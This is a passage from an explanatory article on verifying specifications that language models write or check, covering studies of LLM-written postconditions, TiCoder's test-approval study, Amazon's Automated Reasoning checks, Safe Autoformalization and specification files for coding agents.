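Together, the two models caught 64 of 525 bugs, or about one in eight, using 33,600 postconditions across both settings. The best single arrangement, GPT-4 with the faulty code, caught 47. In that arrangement, 39% of the postconditions were correct for the repaired program, 27% didn't compile, and the remaining 34% or so compiled but failed the tests on the repaired program. A developer looking for an unknown bug has no repaired version to compare with, so they would have to work out whether each failure came from a mistake in the program or in the postcondition.

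Endres and colleagues also sorted 900 of GPT-4's postconditions for short Python exercises by what they checked, and measured how many naturally occurring wrong programs each kind rejected. Nearly half (47%) included a check on the type of the result, such as whether it was a whole number, and these checks rejected only 14% of the wrong programs. Checks that part of the result equalled a particular calculation rejected 82% but appeared in only 18% of the postconditions. The most common check was therefore sound but far from complete. These results are for 2023 models, and current ones probably write better postconditions, but a high rate of correct postconditions still means little unless someone also measures completeness.

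### Approving tests instead of reading code

TiCoder, a system from Lahiri's group, involves the user while a model writes a program. It generates several candidate programs and tests, runs every test on every candidate, and shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly. If two of five candidates pass the test and three fail, either answer eliminates at least two. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", the user might see a test in which [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] give [2,2]. A user who rejects this test has decided that the result shouldn't contain repeats. As with NeuroSTAR's four generators, a misreading that all the candidates share goes unnoticed.

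Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, ran a study with 15 programmers. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but nine came from universities. Each participant did three short tasks, and for each one had to find the correct program among up to five suggestions or say that there was none. They used a different assistant each time:

| Assistant | Tasks judged correctly | Reported mental load, out of 100 |
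|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 45 |
| First asks whether two tests should pass | 84% | 28 |
| First asks for the correct output of two tests | 64% | 30 |

The difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant, while the result for the third assistant could be due to chance. Approving tests took no longer overall than going straight to the programs.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the answer for [1,2,4,6] is 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 approved it, but when the third assistant hid the answer, half of the participants gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a wrong proposal of 3. That mistake would make TiCoder discard every correct program.

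The experimenters also chose the tasks, specified the intended behaviour and selected tests that each eliminated one or two wrong programs. The study is good evidence that approving tests helps people recognise a program that fits a given description. It can't show how well the method captures people's own intentions, or what happens when they are still deciding what they want.

### Amazon's policy checker

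Companies now use formal specifications to check what chatbots tell customers. Amazon's service, Automated Reasoning checks, is the system that Brooker credits to his colleagues. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) first described it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues report tests in a later version of the paper. It works in four steps:

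1. Language models split a written policy into passages and translate each into logical rules, with an English description of every variable.
2. Someone at the company can review and correct the rules.
3. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the question and answer into the same logical vocabulary.
4. If the translations agree, a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

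The paper's running example shows how much depends on the first step. A park charges $50, or three quarters of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the final fee with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of credit and are sold in multiples of five, but the discount then drops to 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough in the low season, and it answers no.

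The solver finds a way for the visitor to get in. With the smaller discount and the processing fee, admission costs $38.125. Fifteen credits, which cost $9, cover $15 of that, and the visitor pays the other $23.125 in cash. The visitor therefore spends $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. But if the "final expense" means the price of admission, however the visitor pays it, the tax is about $3.81, the total is about $35.94, and the chatbot was right. Only the park can say which reading it meant, because the solver can do the arithmetic for either.

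The table shows how often the service approved answers in two tests. The first used questions about 59 documents, with rules that nobody had reviewed, and repeated each check three times. The second used an airline's refund policy before and after people revised the rules.

| Test | Wrong or incomplete answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| 59 documents, rules not reviewed | 10 of 558 | 169 of 1,131 |
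| Airline policy, before review | 2 of 18 | 11 of 44 |
| Airline policy, after review | 0 of 18 | 20 of 44 |

Amazon's headline figure is "soundness" of more than 99%, but it uses the term differently from Lahiri. Its figure is the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals, so 10 wrongful approvals in 1,689 decisions give 99.4%. A service that never approved anything would score 100%. In the first test, 5.6% of the answers that Amazon's service approved were wrong, and it withheld approval from 85% of the correct answers. That may be acceptable where a wrong promise is expensive and staff can handle the answers that the service doesn't approve.

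The airline review took people several hours. They had seen about two thirds of the test questions while revising the rules, so the improvement may not carry over fully to new questions. The review still exposed real problems. The policy first says that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, then makes an exception for those the airline refused to board. The models had translated both statements as strict rules, and the solver reported the conflict. Elsewhere, the policy offers a refund for a delay of five hours without saying whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. Logic could not settle this, because either rule would be consistent.

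### Translating the formula back into English

Another way to check a specification is to translate it back into English and have the author compare the result with what they meant. Amazon's service does this for reviewers who can't read logic. It fills in fixed templates such as "if … then …" instead of using a language model, because a model might add something that isn't in the specification.

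Templates are reliable, but the English they produce can be hard to follow. In the capture-the-flag study, people judged specifications no more accurately when the symbols were translated into indented English. A language model would write more natural sentences, but it might hide an error in the formula by writing what its author probably meant.

Even an accurate translation of a formula back into English can hide a mistake. Strong until and weak until can both be translated as "stay out of the corridor until the cleaners have gone", but only strong until requires the cleaners to leave eventually. The reviewer therefore also needs to see a consequence of the formula, such as "if the cleaners never leave, the robot has failed, even if it delivers the parcel".

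Repeating the forward translation can help find such consequences. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. A language model formalises each requirement several times, with a setting that makes its output more varied, to bring out alternative readings. A solver can then find a case where the formulas differ, for a person to judge.

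### Bracketing a requirement between two formulas

Some uses of a specification need only one of the two properties that make it faithful. A company that enforces a security rule needs what Lahiri calls completeness, meaning that the formula accepts nothing the rule forbids, even if it blocks some set-ups the rule allows. A customer who relies on the rule needs soundness, meaning that the formula is true of everything the rule allows. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) looks for one formula of each kind.

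They start from a pool of candidate formulas. For the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", a model proposes four:

- A: both sides present certificates, and each request carries a signed token.
- B: both sides present certificates, and each request comes from an approved address.
- C: both sides present certificates.
- D: each request includes some valid credentials.

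A solver establishes that A and B each imply C, and that C implies D. Suppose the service must also have two independent layers of protection. The search for a formula to enforce starts with the strictest candidates and tries to relax them. Before relaxing A to C, the program finds the cases that C would newly allow, and a language model judges whether they all satisfy the rule. C would allow a certificate alone, which is only one layer, so the search stops at "A or B".

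The search for a formula to rely on goes in the opposite direction, starting from D and moving to stricter candidates until it stops at C. The two results differ on set-ups with certificates and some other second layer, so the company has to decide whether the second layer must be a token or an approved address, or whether any independent layer will do.

Acar and Goldweber prove that the results are safe for any pool of candidates, as long as the model never accepts a step that it should reject. They acknowledge that any method has to trust some judgement that a formula captures a text. In their own example, the model accepts that the rule guarantees certificates, but a token and an approved address would also make up the two layers it requires, without certificates. A customer who relied on that guarantee could therefore be wrong.

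In a test on 20 security rules from Amazon's cloud service, experts judged all of the method's selections safe. Choosing the most common translation was unsafe in 25% of cases. Acar and Goldweber also had the same judging model assess each candidate as a whole, which led to an unsafe selection in 25% of cases and the rejection of every candidate in another 30%. Breaking the judgement into small steps seems to help, although 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. Among 152 further rules, they confirmed three unsafe selections, but they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged.

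Larger benchmarks usually replace expert judgement with reference formulas, so a high score is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the references are reliable. Saha and colleagues removed 48% of the data in the benchmarks they examined because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

### Specification files for coding agents

Most people who use coding agents write no formulas. Some now keep a specification file, a structured document in plain language that the agent consults as it works. GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro both organise projects this way. The agent helps to draft requirements, then a technical plan, then a list of tasks, and the user can correct each document before the agent writes code. Requirements in Kiro follow a fixed pattern, such as "When a customer cancels an order, the system shall refund the payment."

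The structure has practical benefits. Lahiri grants that it makes work easier to trace, so a reviewer can ask which requirement a piece of code serves. The file also records the shared definitions that Brooker expects later requests to build on. The fixed pattern prompts the author to say when a requirement applies, which helps because, among unstated requirements, models miss conditional ones most often.

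Lahiri objects that the files remain informal, so no program can check code against them. The duplicates example supports him. "When the function receives a list, it shall return the list without duplicates" follows the pattern but is as ambiguous as the original request. A user could approve it, and the agent could trace every line of code back to it, without ruling out either reading.

In practice, specification files written in prose can still be partly checked. Another model can review the code against the prose, though it may share the first model's misreading. An agent can also turn individual requirements into tests, and Brooker mentions property-based testing as a way to add structure to the process. If the file includes the example [1,2,3,2,4] → [1,3,4], a program can check the code against it. Neither Lahiri nor Brooker gives measurements of how much specification files improve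 the finished software.

Replacing the prose with contracts would make the specification harder for its author to check. The author of a refund policy can read "the system shall refund the payment" and object to it, but may approve a Dafny contract without noticing that an empty list satisfies it. If the file keeps the sentence and adds a few examples marked right or wrong, the author can still check the wording, and a computer can check the code against the examples.
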